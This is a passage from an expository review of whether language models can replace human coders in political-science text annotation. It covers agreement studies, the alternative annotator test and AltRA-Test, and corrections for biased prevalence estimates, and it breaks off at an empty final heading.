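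ContentBench is still useful for finding models that fail on clear cases. GPT-4o-mini recognised only 26% of the 500 posts that Haman selected as hard sarcasm, and most of the models that missed such posts took them for sincere praise. GPT-4o-mini's extra "against" labels on the Canadian tweets are therefore unlikely to have come mostly from sarcasm that the crowd workers missed.

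## Fourteen political-science studies relabelled: are models as reliable as human coders?

Researchers who use models to produce the reference labels assume that models code about as well as people. The claim that they do dates back to March 2023, four months after OpenAI released ChatGPT.

### ChatGPT against crowd workers

*ChatGPT Outperforms Crowd-Workers for Text-Annotation Tasks* (Gilardi, Alizadeh and Kubli, 2023) compared ChatGPT, then running GPT-3.5, with Amazon Mechanical Turk crowd workers on 6,183 tweets and news articles. Most of the texts were about content moderation, the rules social media platforms use to remove or flag posts. Trained political science students had labelled them by relevance, stance, topic and framing, with two students labelling each text. ChatGPT and the crowd workers got the same codebooks as the students.

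ChatGPT matched the students' labels about 25 percentage points more often than the crowd workers did. It cost a third of a cent per label, about a thirtieth of the crowd's price. On the yes-or-no question of whether a text was relevant, its accuracy ranged from 59% for tweets from January 2023 to 83% for tweets by members of Congress.

Those scores cover only the texts on which both students agreed, so the students would automatically score 100%. We can use them to compare ChatGPT with the crowd workers but not with trained coders. They also leave out the coding of news articles for stance, topic and policy frames, which the team abandoned because people could not do it.

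The paper's abstract goes further and puts ChatGPT's "intercoder agreement" above that of both the crowd workers and the trained students. These are the average figures:

| Who labelled each text twice | Same label both times |
|---|---|
| Two crowd workers | 56% |
| Two trained students | 79% |
| ChatGPT, two runs at the default temperature of 1 | 91% |
| ChatGPT, two runs at a temperature of 0.2 | 97% |

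The last two rows compare the model with itself, so they measure stability, while the students' 79% is agreement between different people.

A fair comparison with the students' agreement with each other would use ChatGPT's agreement with one student, and the published numbers give a rough upper limit for that. Suppose two students agree on 79% of texts and ChatGPT matches them on 83% of those, its best relevance score. On the other 21%, it can match at most one of the two students. Its average agreement with a student is then at most 0.79 × 0.83 + 0.21 × 0.5 = 0.76, slightly below the students' 0.79. With an accuracy of 70%, its score on the older content-moderation tweets, the limit is 0.66.

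The 91% and 97% have since been cited as if they were ordinary intercoder agreement, for example in a table of earlier studies in *LLMs outperform outsourced human coders on complex textual analysis* (Bermejo, Gago and colleagues, 2025). That paper's own comparison is sounder. Experts agreed on labels for 210 Spanish news articles about municipal debt, and four models from 2023 and 2024 came closer to those labels than paid university students did on all five tasks. Like Gilardi and colleagues, though, Bermejo and colleagues used the most careful coders as the standard, so the models could only beat the less careful ones.

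### Early doubts and a defence

One of the first objections to LLM annotation was that companies control the models. In *The Dangers of Using Proprietary LLMs for Research* (2024), Ollion, Shen and colleagues warned against relying on commercial systems because nobody can rerun the labelling if a company changes or withdraws its model. Two years later, this looks like a reason to choose a different model rather than to avoid LLM annotation. Nakamura and colleagues found that medium and large open-weight models, which researchers can download and keep, did about as well as the best commercial ones.

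Other researchers doubted the models' accuracy. *Are Chatbots Reliable Text Annotators? Sometimes* (Kristensen-McLachlan, Canavan and colleagues, 2023) was first published as *Chatbots Are Not Reliable Text Annotators* and advised against ChatGPT because its performance varied from task to task and conventional classifiers did better. *Automated Annotation with Generative AI Requires Validation* (Pangakis, Wolken and Fasching, 2023) gave reasons to expect such variation to last even as models improve, since performance depends on the prompt, the peculiarities of the texts and the difficulty of the concept.

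The strongest early result in the models' favour came from Törnberg's *Large Language Models Outperform Expert Coders and Supervised Classifiers* (2024), in which GPT-4 judged the party of politicians in 11 countries, each from a single tweet. Bermejo and colleagues give its accuracy as 93.4%, against 86.0% for the majority vote of political-science experts. This test avoids the problem of choosing a human standard, because a politician's party is a matter of record. But few of the concepts social scientists code, such as whether a speech was emotive, can be looked up in this way. Törnberg did not advocate unchecked use, and his guide to best practices describes the field as an academic "Wild West" without agreed standards.

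### Crowd workers who use models

Comparisons with crowd workers have become harder to interpret because some workers now use models too. In *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, Veselovsky, Ribeiro and West (2023) reran a summarising task on Mechanical Turk. Using workers' keystrokes and a detector of machine-written text, they estimated that 33% to 46% of workers had used a language model. Summarising is tedious and easy to do with a chatbot, so the share may well be lower for a task that takes one click per text.

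Suppose that workers who read the texts agree with each other on 56% of them and with the model on 60%. A third of the workers then start copying the model's answers, which are the same on 97% of texts from one run to the next. The average worker's agreement with the model rises to ⅔ × 0.60 + ⅓ × 0.97 = 0.72, and agreement between two random workers rises from 56% to 62%. The copying makes the crowd look more reliable and the model look more accurate, although neither has improved.

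Copying biases the comparison in the model's favour when crowd labels are the reference. When trained coders are the reference, as in Gilardi and colleagues' study, copying raises the crowd's score towards the model's and understates the model's lead, so it is unlikely to explain their 25-point gap. Copying is a greater concern in studies that validate a model against a crowd alone. Schroeder and colleagues' experiment, in which workers mostly adopted the GPT-4 labels they saw, suggests that even workers who only consult a model will move towards its labels.

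### Fourteen studies and one set of instructions

Nakamura and colleagues tried to compare people and models without treating either as correct. They took 13 articles published in leading political science journals between 2018 and 2025, and added a fourteenth, on when governments present climate change as a security threat, because it would be hard to code. From each article they chose one concept and drew 100 random texts. Each text raised the same yes-or-no question of whether it fit the concept.

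Thirteen models, from Mistral 7B (May 2024) to GPT-5.5 (April 2026), and three doctoral students, who are the study's authors, labelled the texts using the same written instructions. The students did no training or practice round. They also didn't discuss hard cases, because doing so would have given them information that the models lacked.

Their agreement varied enormously. The last column below follows from the published pairwise agreement.

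| Concept | Krippendorff's alpha | Texts (of 100) on which all three students agreed |
|---|---|---|
| Negative campaigning | 0.87 | 98 |
| Taxes | 0.75 | 90 |
| Moral rhetoric | 0.46 | 77 |
| Commercial issues in diplomacy | 0.37 | 85 |
| Adversary's domestic politics | 0.27 | 46 |
| Emotive rhetoric | −0.02 | 30 |

On emotive rhetoric, three coders choosing labels by coin toss would have agreed on about 25 texts. The students disagreed over parliamentary speeches in which a minister thanks a colleague or praises her campaign, and it is unclear whether such ordinary courtesy counts as emotion.

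Nakamura and colleagues split the 14 studies into the seven with higher human agreement and the seven with lower. In the first group, the students' average alpha with each other was 0.61, and their alpha with each model except Mistral 7B was between 0.47 and 0.64. In the second group, the students' average alpha with each other was 0.28, and their alpha with each of the same 12 models was between 0.29 and 0.44.

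In the harder studies, the models agreed with the students more than the students agreed with one another. This can happen if each student's labels combine a shared reading with personal quirks, because an annotator with fewer quirks will match each student better than the students match each other. Majority voting gives the same benefit. Replacing one model with the majority vote of all the models raised alpha with individual students by 0.07, and replacing one student with the majority vote of the three students raised alpha with individual models by 0.08.

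Nakamura and colleagues paid 165 American crowd workers to label 20 texts each, half of them texts on which the models agreed most and half on which they agreed least. Across the studies, the crowd workers' alpha with the students averaged 0.13 lower than the models'. The survey blocked copying and pasting and included a field, invisible to people, to catch automated respondents.

A further comparison suggests that these defences mostly worked. For two of the studies, the researchers published agreement rates on the 20 easiest texts. Two models gave the same answer 99% of the time, while two crowd workers did so only 60% of the time. Workers copying from models would have agreed far more often.

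### How good a benchmark the students are

"As reliable as human coders" here means as reliable as these three coders with these instructions. Nakamura and colleagues say a trained team would probably do better than their benchmark. The hospital-review coders in Wuxi, using a manual they had tested on several hundred reviews, reached kappas of 0.80 and 0.84, whereas only one of the 14 tasks here gets above 0.75.

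The coding instructions gave little detail. Most of the original studies had published no codebook, so the researchers gave each article to GPT-5.5 and asked for a definition of at most ten words, plus rules of at most ten words each for "yes", "no" and borderline cases. They then checked the drafts against the article. Some of the borderline rules describe a kind of case without saying how to label it. The rule for climate security, for example, reads "Existential harm or sea-level threats without security jurisdiction". One of the texts that annotators disagreed on is such a case, a Maldives speech about climate change threatening the survival of the country's people.

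GPT-5.5 drafted the instructions and also served as one of the annotators, and a model may find its own phrasing easier to follow than a student does. To address this, the researchers repeated the exercise with three sets of detailed instructions written by other scholars, again on 100 texts each. When sorting British manifesto sentences into economic policy, social policy or neither, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 reached an alpha of about 0.44 with the original expert coders, who had reached 0.45 with each other. When identifying nostalgia in party manifestos, GPT-5.5 reached 0.54 and the original coders 0.56.

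The third set used the 12-category codebook of political violence in Pakistan on which Mistral 7B had done poorly in Halterman and Keith's 2024 tests. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 reached alphas of 0.64 and 0.67 with the original labels, well above the doctoral students' average of 0.46. The data date from 2015 and could have been in the models' training data, but the results are still a large improvement on those of small models two years earlier. The weaker models did not always match human coders on these longer codebooks.

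The student coders were also the paper's authors. They knew the hypotheses and, unlike the models, had read the articles in full. This matters less than it might. Three of the original studies had human labels for the same concept, and the students disagreed with those labels no more than they disagreed with each other. The students also recruited five political scientists who publish on two of the topics. On easy texts, these specialists' agreement was 90% with both the students and the models.

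Small samples are a more serious limit. Each study has only 100 texts, and the 0.87 for negative campaigning depends entirely on two texts that the students coded differently. One more disagreement would have lowered it to about 0.80. Averages over seven studies are steadier, but their confidence intervals are too wide to rule out moderate differences between models and people. Nakamura and colleagues call the agreement "comparable" without setting in advance how large a gap would count as a difference. The alternative annotator test is an attempt to address this problem.

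### Texts that divide people also divide models

The models matched a student coder less often on texts where the other two students disagreed. The researchers scored each model against each of the three students in turn, sorting the texts by whether the other two agreed. In the studies with higher human agreement, the models matched the third student on 89% of the texts where the other two agreed and 66% of those where they didn't. In the other studies, the figures were 81% and 65%.

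In the published counts, when two students agreed on a text's label, the third chose the same label about 93% of the time in the first group of studies and 84% in the second. On the same test, the 13 models, including the weak ones, averaged only three or four percentage points lower.

Models also disagreed more with each other on the texts that split the student coders. The researchers measured this with Gini impurity, 2p(1 − p), where p is the share of models answering "yes". It is 0 when all the models agree and 0.5 when they divide evenly. In the studies with higher human agreement, it averaged 0.075 where the students were unanimous and 0.250 where they split. With 13 models, two dissenters produce a value of about 0.25.

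Nakamura and colleagues ran seven open models with 64 versions of each prompt, made by adding or removing six components. For six of the models, the label changed more often on texts that had divided the students. The exception, Mistral 7B, was unstable on both kinds of text. *What Is Actually Being Annotated?* (2026) proposes reporting this kind of stability as a separate measure called inter-prompt reliability, which is how consistently a model labels a text when the prompt's wording changes but its meaning does not. Rerunning a model with the same prompt was a less dependable guide to which texts had divided the students. Over ten runs at temperature 1, GPT-OSS-20B changed its label at least once on 41% of those texts and 11% of the others, but four of the seven models showed no clear difference.

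Nakamura and colleagues conclude that much of the disagreement comes from ambiguity in the text or the coding rule rather than from errors peculiar to models. The evidence fits this conclusion, but it would look the same if people and models were both misreading difficult texts that have a right answer, such as sarcastic posts.

*Enhancing LLM-Based Data Annotation with Error Decomposition* (2026) tries to separate the two causes. It sorts errors by source (the task or the particular model) and by type (confusing neighbouring categories or misidentifying the concept). People label a small set of texts to estimate how ambiguous the task is, and a calculation uses that estimate to divide up the model's observed errors. The method is for ordered scales, where "neighbouring" has a clear meaning.

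### What a clearer codebook changed

If vague rules cause disagreement, better rules should reduce it. Nakamura and colleagues tested this on one study of Cold War advice to American presidents, in which coders judged whether a passage dealt with an adversary's domestic politics. They wrote a longer codebook with explicit rules on what to include and exclude and guidance for mixed cases, and everyone labelled the same 100 texts again.

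The students' alpha rose from 0.27 to 0.64. Several recent models reached an alpha of between 0.54 and 0.64 with the students. Mistral 7B and the smallest Qwen model did worse than before, apparently because they couldn't follow the longer instructions.

The students' improvement may not be entirely due to the clearer rules. They wrote those rules after labelling the same texts, so they may have remembered the cases or shaped the rules around them. The models kept no memory between rounds, so their improvement is better evidence. The crowd workers provided the cleanest test because each saw only one version of the codebook. On the 20 texts, Gini impurity among the workers fell by 0.13 with the clearer rules, but their agreement with the students rose by only 0.055, with a confidence interval that includes zero.

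The researchers switched parts of the prompt on and off across all 14 studies. Explicit classification rules helped most, raising average agreement with the students by about three percentage points. Telling the model to play an expert added about one point, and summarising the article and its data added almost nothing. These effects are small compared with the gain from rewriting the codebook, which suggests that effort is better spent on the rules than on the style of the prompt.

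### Finding ambiguous texts and living with them

The proposed procedure is based on the pattern of disagreement. Researchers first write a codebook and code a small random sample by hand, revising the rules where the sample exposes gaps. They then run several models over more texts and read the texts on which the models disagree, since those are the most likely to expose further gaps. Before comparing the models, they drop any that falls well short of human agreement, because its disagreements may reflect its own weakness.

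The specialists' labels support using models this way. The specialists agreed with each other 93% of the time on the ten texts per study where the models agreed most, and 60% of the time on the ten where the models agreed least. A list of texts that experts are likely to disagree about is very useful to a researcher with 100,000 posts and a week of coding time.

Reading only those texts would miss mistakes that all the models share, though. Kohli's nine judges made such mistakes when they agreed unanimously on wrong answers. A text that every model misreads the same way never reaches the list. Only the hand-coded random sample could catch it, so researchers should not shrink that sample to save time for the disputed texts.

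Some texts will stay ambiguous however good the rules become. For these Nakamura and colleagues propose *ambiguity-aware bounds*, a range for the share of texts in a class:

lowest share = clear texts labelled "yes" / all texts

highest share = (clear texts labelled "yes" + ambiguous texts) / all texts

If 9% of posts clearly oppose a vaccine and 12% are ambiguous, the share opposing it lies between 9% and 21%. The researcher can report this range without deciding what the ambiguous posts mean. Ordinary corrections, including prediction-powered inference, assume that every text has one true label.

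Nobody can judge 100,000 posts for ambiguity by hand, so the models' disagreement stands in for that judgement and a random sample corrects it. Each text starts with the models' verdict, 1 for ambiguous or 0 for clear. For a text in the human-checked sample, the researcher adds

(human verdict − models' verdict) / share of texts checked

If people check 5% of the texts, a post that the models labelled clear but a person labels ambiguous scores 0 + 1 / 0.05 = 20, because it represents 20 such posts in the collection. On average, the result equals what checking every text would have given.

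The width of the range equals the share of ambiguous texts. If a researcher counted every text on which the three students disagreed as ambiguous, the range would span 10 percentage points for taxes, 28 on average across the 14 studies and 70 for emotive rhetoric. Nakamura and colleagues recommend calling a text ambiguous whenever a defensible alternative exists, which widens the range further, and they acknowledge that it may be uninformative when many texts are ambiguous.

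The basic version also assumes that the labels on clear texts are correct, so a mistake that all the models share affects both ends of the range. An extension relaxes this assumption.

### Why another relabelling found low agreement

A year earlier, Yang, Wang, Zhou and Xu had relabelled 14 published political-science studies with 15 models for *Data Annotation with Large Language Models* (2025) and reached a much more pessimistic conclusion. Yang (2025) wrote on Bluesky that the models agreed poorly with the original labels and only moderately with one another. Rerunning the original analyses with the models' labels gave highly variable estimates and often changed the studies' conclusions.

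According to a reader's notes on the paper, *Yang, Wang, Zhou & Xu (2025) — LLM Annotation Evaluation*, agreement (alpha) between the models and the original labels ranged from 0.12 to 0.41, and between pairs of models from 0.16 to 0.69. Conclusions changed 37% of the time.

Part of the contrast with Nakamura and colleagues comes from using different standards. The notes compare the alphas of 0.12 to 0.41 with a recommended minimum of 0.8, while Nakamura and colleagues compare their models with three people, who averaged 0.45 across the 14 studies. The models in both projects fall short of 0.8, as do the people in all but one study.

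The reference labels also differ. Yang and colleagues scored the models against the original annotations, some of which came from supervised classifiers. Where a classifier was wrong, a correct label from the model counts as an error. If a class makes up 20% of texts and the classifier has a sensitivity of 0.70 and a specificity of 0.90, an annotator who labelled every text correctly would reach an alpha of only 0.58 against the classifier. Nakamura and colleagues did not use the original labels in their main comparison. Of the original classifications in their 14 studies, eight came from topic models (programs that group texts by the words they share) and one came from human coders.

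The range of models probably matters as well. Yang and colleagues tested models with 4 billion to 120 billion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training, and found that the larger ones did better. Nakamura and colleagues included several newer commercial models, and their one clear failure was a small model. Their strongest models scored 0.44 to 0.67 against original labels produced by people, higher than any model in Yang and colleagues' study. But that comparison covered only three tasks and used much fuller codebooks, so we can't tell which difference between the studies mattered most.

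Both projects found, however, that models agree more with people where the models agree more with each other. According to the reader's notes, Yang and colleagues saw high agreement when the evidence was explicit in the text and low agreement when coders had to make inferences, which matches the gap between taxes and emotive rhetoric.

Nakamura and colleagues' result does least to answer the finding that conclusions changed. Two annotators with an alpha of 0.45 label many texts differently, so a regression run on one set of labels can easily come out differently on the other, even when both annotators are human teams. A fair test would rerun each analysis with a second set of human labels and see whether conclusions changed less than 37% of the time. Yang found that methods for correcting the estimates reduce bias but usually widen the margin of error, and need 600 to 1,000 or more human-labelled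 texts to be worth using.

### Equal agreement with unequal errors

Even if a model agrees with human coders as often as they agree with each other, its mistakes can do more damage. Suppose 200 of 1,000 texts belong to a class. Two human coders each miss 40 of them and wrongly flag 40 others, independently of each other. A model finds all 200 and wrongly flags 64 others.

| | Human coder | Model |
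|---|---|---|
| Texts labelled wrongly | 80 | 64 |
| Agreement with a human coder | 86% | 86% |
| Alpha with a human coder | 0.56 | 0.61 |
| Share of texts it puts in the class | 20% | 26.4% |

The model makes fewer mistakes than either human coder and agrees with them as well as they agree with each other, so it would pass a test based on agreement. But it overestimates how common the class is by more than six percentage points, because its errors all go in one direction while the human coders' errors cancel out.

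Different people tend to err in different directions, so a team that divides the work averages out some of its members' biases. Their errors don't always cancel, as the Canadian crowd workers' low sensitivity showed. But a single model labelling 100,000 posts applies the same bias to every post. Researchers can check for this bias with the labels they already have by reporting, beside the alpha, the share of texts that each coder and each model put in the class.

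## The alternative annotator test: a statistical rule for replacing human coders

In Nakamura and colleagues' work, recent models roughly matched attentive coders, but researchers still need a rule for how large a gap would disqualify a model. No fixed cutoff, such as the F1 of 0.8 or kappa of 0.6 that many researchers look for, suits every task, because people's own scores vary too much. The students who coded political texts reached an alpha of 0.87 on negative campaigning and 0.27 on an adversary's domestic politics, so a model scoring 0.6 would be a poor substitute for a student on the first task but better than one on the second.

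Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, replaced the cutoff with the alt-test, which checks whether a model matches a group of coders about as well as the group's own members do. GPT-4o passed with an accuracy of 0.38 at sorting word pairs into 16 kinds of relation, while Mistral 7B failed with an accuracy of 0.78 at judging sentiment in restaurant reviews. Crowd workers had labelled both datasets, and any two of them agreed on 33% of the word pairs and 86% of the review labels.

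### How the test works

The researcher takes one coder out of the group and calculates two scores for each text:

model's score = share of the remaining coders who chose the model's label

coder's score = share of the remaining coders who chose the left-out coder's label

Whichever score is higher wins the text, and equal scores are a tie. Let ρ(model) be the share of texts on which the model wins or ties, and ρ(coder) the share on which the coder wins or ties. The coder's lead over the model is then

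d̄ = ρ(coder) − ρ(model)

A lead of 0.09 means that the coder won nine more texts in every hundred than the model did.

Because a model costs far less than a person, it may be worth using even if it is slightly worse. Calderon and colleagues therefore allow it a shortfall, ε (epsilon), and test whether the coder's lead is smaller than that:

t = (d̄ − ε) / (s / √n)

n is the number of texts, and s is the standard deviation of the scores for each text, which are 1 if the coder wins, −1 if the model wins and 0 if they tie. If t is far enough below zero, the model "wins" against that coder, although it may still be slightly worse.

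The researcher repeats this for every coder. More tests mean more chances of a lucky win, so the alt-test uses the Benjamini–Yekutieli procedure, a standard correction for related tests. With m coders, the threshold for the i-th smallest p-value is

(i / m) × 0.05 / (1 + 1/2 + … + 1/m)

The model wins against the coder with the largest p-value below its own threshold, and against every coder with a smaller p-value. The winning rate, ω, is the share of coders the model wins against. The model passes the test if ω is at least 0.5.

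Calderon and colleagues recommend at least three coders, because with two, the test shows only which one the model resembles more. The t-test needs at least 30 texts, and they advise 50 to 100. They suggest an ε of 0.2 for expert coders, 0.15 for trained students and 0.1 for crowd workers, since replacing an expert saves the most money.

### An example with three coders

Suppose three trained students, A, B and C, label 100 posts as opposed to a vaccine or not. They all agree on 80 posts, and the model gives the other label on 11 of those. On the remaining 20 posts one student is outvoted: A three times, B six times and C eleven times. The model gives the majority label on two of the three posts where A is outvoted, five of B's six and nine of C's eleven.

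A student wins a text only when all three students agree and the model differs, so each student wins the same 11 posts. The model wins against a student when that student is outvoted and the model sides with the other two. Everything else is a tie. With ε at 0.15:

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Posts the student wins | 11 | 11 | 11 |
| Posts the model wins | 2 | 5 | 9 |
| Student's lead, d̄ | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.02 |
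| t | −1.71 | −2.26 | −2.90 |
| p-value | 0.045 | 0.013 | 0.002 |
| Threshold | 0.027 | 0.018 | 0.009 |
| Does the model win? | No | Yes | Yes |

The winning rate is 2/3, so the model passes. It does not win against A, the student outvoted least often, but it would have without the correction for multiple tests.

The result depends heavily on ε. With the same labels, the model wins against none of the three human annotators at an ε of 0.1 but against all three at 0.2.

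### Where models passed and failed

Calderon and colleagues ran the test on ten datasets with six models from 2024. Two of the models could not read the images in two of the datasets, which left 56 pairings of model and dataset. With no examples in the prompt, models passed in 25 of these pairings. GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini each passed on six datasets, and Mistral 7B passed on one.

The dataset closest to social-science coding consisted of news articles about climate change, with 22 yes-or-no questions about how each article framed the issue. Four annotators with backgrounds in social and political science labelled the articles after long training. All four commercial models won against all four annotators, even though the models matched the majority label only 69% to 80% of the time.

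No model passed the test for rating machine-written summaries or for choosing the better of two chatbot conversations. Adding four labelled examples to the prompt let two models pass for the summaries, but nothing worked for the conversations.

Models could also pass the test on some questions about a text and fail it on others. One dataset covered ten qualities of replies to messages from queer teenagers. Five of the six models passed on whether a reply was sensitive, but none passed on whether it suited the teenager's mental state, seemed authentic or dealt with the whole situation. A codebook with several labels, such as topic and stance, therefore needs a separate test for each.

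Trying many models and prompts makes it more likely that one combination will pass. *Rubric-Based AES with LLM Ensembles* (2026) applied the alt-test to grading students' written answers in economics and medicine. At least one combination of model and prompt passed on 90 of the 103 grading criteria, but only 2,423 of the 5,787 combinations tested (42%) passed. The paper rightly presents the 90 as an upper bound, because each criterion had about 56 combinations to choose from. Some of those passes may be luck, so researchers should run the test on texts they didn't use to choose the combination.

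### When no two texts have the same coders

The alt-test compares the model with each coder individually, so every coder has to label enough texts for a meaningful comparison. But many projects spread the work over a large crowd. In *STATe-of-Thoughts* (2026), 288 people each rated ten pairs of texts, so the individual tests were too weak for the winning rate to be meaningful. The researchers instead used ρ(model), averaged over all the coders, which estimates how often the model does at least as well as a randomly chosen coder. It is useful for ranking models but has no pass mark.

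In *ALTRA-TEST*, Omar, Dror and colleagues (2026), who include all three creators of the alt-test, proposed a version of it that ignores who gave which label. The AltRA-Test needs at least three human labels on every text, but different people can label different texts. The pregnancy study would still not qualify, because its third coder saw only the disputed posts.

The procedure is a bootstrap, which estimates uncertainty by redrawing the sample many times:

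1. Draw texts at random from the sample, with replacement, until there are as many as in the original.
2. For each text, draw three of its human labels. Make a copy of this panel in which the model's label replaces one of the three.
3. Calculate Krippendorff's alpha across all the human panels and across all the mixed panels.
4. Add a margin to the mixed alpha and subtract the human alpha:

α(mixed) − α(human) + 0.1 × (1 − α(human))

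5. Repeat a few hundred times. The model passes if the result is above zero in at least 95% of the repetitions.

The margin allows the mixed panels up to 10% more disagreement than the human panels. For example, the mixed alpha can be up to 0.04 lower if the human alpha is 0.60, and up to 0.07 lower if it is 0.30.

Omar and colleagues first tried the test on simulated labels, where they knew the right answers. The test accepted 88% of the models that were more accurate than the simulated annotators when it used 100 texts, and 98% when it used 200. It wrongly accepted fewer than 5% of the less accurate models. For yes-or-no labels, which are common in social science, it accepted only 82% of the more accurate models even with 200 texts, so studies that use such labels need larger samples.

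They then tested 18 models on up to 300 items from each of 20 real datasets of text, images, audio and video. When the models reasoned before answering, they passed in 71 of 201 model-dataset pairings (35%). Using each model's best prompting method raised this to 95 (47%), though some of that gain is luck, since the researchers picked the best method using the same items they tested on. With its best method, Gemini 3.1 Pro passed on 16 of the 20 datasets, and GPT-5.6 Luna on 9 of 17.

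Whether a model passed the test depended more on the task than on the model. Every model passed when predicting the star ratings of restaurant reviews, but none passed when judging the severity of hate speech, the persuasiveness of an argument or the intensity of loneliness in a text. Human annotators agreed almost perfectly about loneliness, with an alpha of 0.90, but replacing one label in three with the best model's lowered alpha to 0.69.

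One image dataset had known right answers, so the test could be checked on real data. Eight of the nine combinations of model and prompt that were at least as accurate as the average person passed the test, and none of the 36 less accurate ones did. But the task was to name the object in a photograph, which people got right 94% of the time. This result is weak evidence of how the test performs on labels such as stance, where the right answer is disputed.

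The AltRA-Test and the alt-test often disagree. Omar and colleagues could run both in 94 cases, and the verdicts matched in 68. On a dataset about irony, nine of eleven models passed the AltRA-Test and none passed the alt-test. On one about the safety of chatbot conversations, four models passed the AltRA-Test and nine passed the alt-test. Nobody knows which verdicts were right, so researchers should choose their test before they see the results.

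### Careless coders and generous allowances

Both tests compare a model with whichever people the researcher recruited, so less accurate coders make it easier to pass. Suppose a model labels 85% of posts correctly on a yes-or-no question, and the coders' mistakes are unrelated. Against three coders who are each right 95% of the time, each coder's expected lead over the model is 0.09. Against three who are each right 80% of the time, the model is expected to lead by 0.03. With 100 posts and an ε of 0.1, the model will typically fail against the first group and pass against the second.

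Calderon and colleagues acknowledge that researchers could exploit this. They advise publishing the coders' agreement with each other and using an ε below 0.1 when that agreement is low. Poor agreement can also hurt the model, because noisy human labels make it harder to show that a model of similar quality is good enough. With many possible labels, however, careless coders rarely match each other, which produces ties and makes the test easier to pass.

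Calderon and colleagues suggest an ε of 0.2 for experts, which is hard to defend if accuracy matters most. At that value, the model in this example would usually pass against the careful coders too, even though it makes three times as many mistakes as they do. Calderon and colleagues accept any value the researcher can justify. In their experiments, almost every model failed when ε was below 0.05 and passed when it was above 0.3, so the choice between those values often decides the result. Readers can judge a pass better if the researcher also reports the smallest ε at which the model would have passed.

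The AltRA-Test has a fixed default margin, but the margin widens as the human annotators disagree more. In simulations, a program that labelled texts at random passed between 62% and 92% of the time when the human alpha was below 0.05, and never when it was above 0.1. Omar and colleagues recommend the test only where the human alpha is at least 0.2, which would rule out the emotive rhetoric task, where the students' alpha was −0.02.

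Rare classes cause a different problem for the alt-test. If three experts all label the same ten of 100 posts "opposed" to a vaccine and the rest "not opposed", a program that labels every post "not opposed" loses to each expert on ten posts and ties on 90. With an ε of 0.2, it wins against all three experts. Something similar happened in the summary ratings. People gave 89% of the summaries the top score for consistency, and Mistral 7B gave it to 97%. Mistral was the only model to pass on consistency, although its scores barely correlated with the human scores.

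Calderon and colleagues propose weighting each text by the inverse of how common its majority label is, so that every class counts equally. In the vaccine example, this raises each expert's lead from 0.10 to 0.50, and the program fails the test. Weighting also makes the estimates less precise, because the 100 weighted posts provide only as much information as 36 unweighted ones. For a class as rare as opposition to vaccines, a team would need several hundred posts.

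A model can also pass against all the coders together and still match some of them poorly. Omar and colleagues divided the chatbot-safety dataset's 123 raters into 13 groups by age, education, gender and race. Four models passed with all the raters together, but only one, Gemma 3 12B, passed within every group. The other three failed among Latinx raters. They failed narrowly, and a model has many chances to fail across 13 tests, so this is weak evidence of a real mismatch. A study comparing opinion between groups would still need to test each group separately.

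Neither test can detect a mistake that the model shares with the coders. Passing also does not show that a model's errors cancel out. If all 11 posts on which the model contradicted the three students were false alarms, it would report about 26% opposition where the students' majority found 15%, and its winning rate would still be 2/3. With enough texts, the AltRA-Test would likewise pass the earlier invented model that overstated a class by more than six percentage points. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) points out that roughly random errors mainly weaken the relationships a regression finds, but large systematic errors bias the estimates however many texts the researcher adds.

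## Posts about AI in health care: estimating opinion from uncorrected model labels

Systematic labelling errors do the most damage when the finding is itself the share of items given a particular label. In *Global Sentiment Toward Health AI at the Dawn of the ChatGPT Era*, Wass, Wu and colleagues (2026) collected English-language posts about AI and health that people and organisations published on X between January and early December 2023. They reported that 65.26% of the posts were positive about health AI (95% interval 65.11% to 65.4%). They labelled the posts with GPT-3.5-Turbo, a cheap OpenAI model of that period, and calculated the share as if every label were correct.

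### A benchmark of 150 posts per question

The model answered seven questions about each post, one on its overall sentiment and six on whether it presented health AI as safe, useful, trustworthy, respectful of privacy, ethical and of good quality. For each question, researchers labelled 150 posts by hand, 50 in each of three classes, all from outside the study period. They tried GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 with four kinds of prompt and set the pass mark in advance at a weighted F1 above 0.6.

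GPT-3.5 passed on all seven questions, with scores from 0.61 for trustworthiness to 0.71 for sentiment. For four of the seven, the lower end of the confidence interval was below 0.6. GPT-4 scored higher on every question, including 0.74 on sentiment and 0.79 on safety, where GPT-3.5 scored 0.64. The team labelled the full collection with GPT-3.5 to save money.

Using GPT-4 to label a random sample of 10,000 posts would also have saved money, with a sampling error of about plus or minus one percentage point on the worldwide share. The regional comparisons would have needed more posts, since one region had only 6,375 in total.

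The benchmark also gives little information about the kinds of mistakes GPT-3.5 made, because the article reports one weighted F1 per question and no confusion matrix. It doesn't report agreement between human coders either. The researchers chose the best prompts using the same 150 posts they used for scoring, so the scores are probably a little too high. They planned two more questions, on importance and accessibility, but dropped them because they found too few posts denying that health AI was important or accessible.

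### Working back to the true share

The share a model reports follows the same equation as in the vaccine example, sensitivity × true share + false positive rate × (1 − true share), where the false positive rate is one minus specificity. Anyone who knows the two error rates can turn the equation round:

true share = (observed share − false positive rate) / (sensitivity − false positive rate)

Epidemiologists call this the Rogan–Gladen estimator, after a 1978 paper on screening tests. The error rates for the health AI posts are not in the article, so the two sets below are invented. Either could produce a weighted F1 of 0.71 on a benchmark of this size.

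| | First illustration | Second illustration |
|---|---|---|
| Positive posts labelled positive | 40 of 50 (0.80) | 45 of 50 (0.90) |
| Other posts labelled positive | 15 of 100 (0.15) | 30 of 100 (0.30) |
| True share positive, if the model reports 65.26% | 77% | 59% |
| 95% interval around the true share | 64–91% | 49–69% |

So the reported 65% could be 12 points too low or 6 points too high, with the same F1 in both cases.

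The two corrections go in opposite directions because each pair of error rates has its own break-even point, the true share at which misses and false alarms cancel. Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*, give the formula:

break-even share = false positive rate / (1 − sensitivity + false positive rate)

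The break-even share is 43% in the first illustration and 75% in the second. Uncorrected model labels overestimate a class's share when the true share is below break-even and underestimate it when the true share is above.

The intervals in the last row are wide because 50 positive posts and 100 others are too few to estimate the error rates precisely. In the first illustration, the interval is about 90 times as wide as the published one. Both calculations also treat neutral and negative posts alike. Neutral posts are half of the non-positive posts in the benchmark but, according to the model's own labels, nearly three quarters of those in the collection. If GPT-3.5 mistook neutral posts for positive ones more often than it did negative posts, its false positive rate would therefore be higher in the collection than on the benchmark.

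### What the published interval covers

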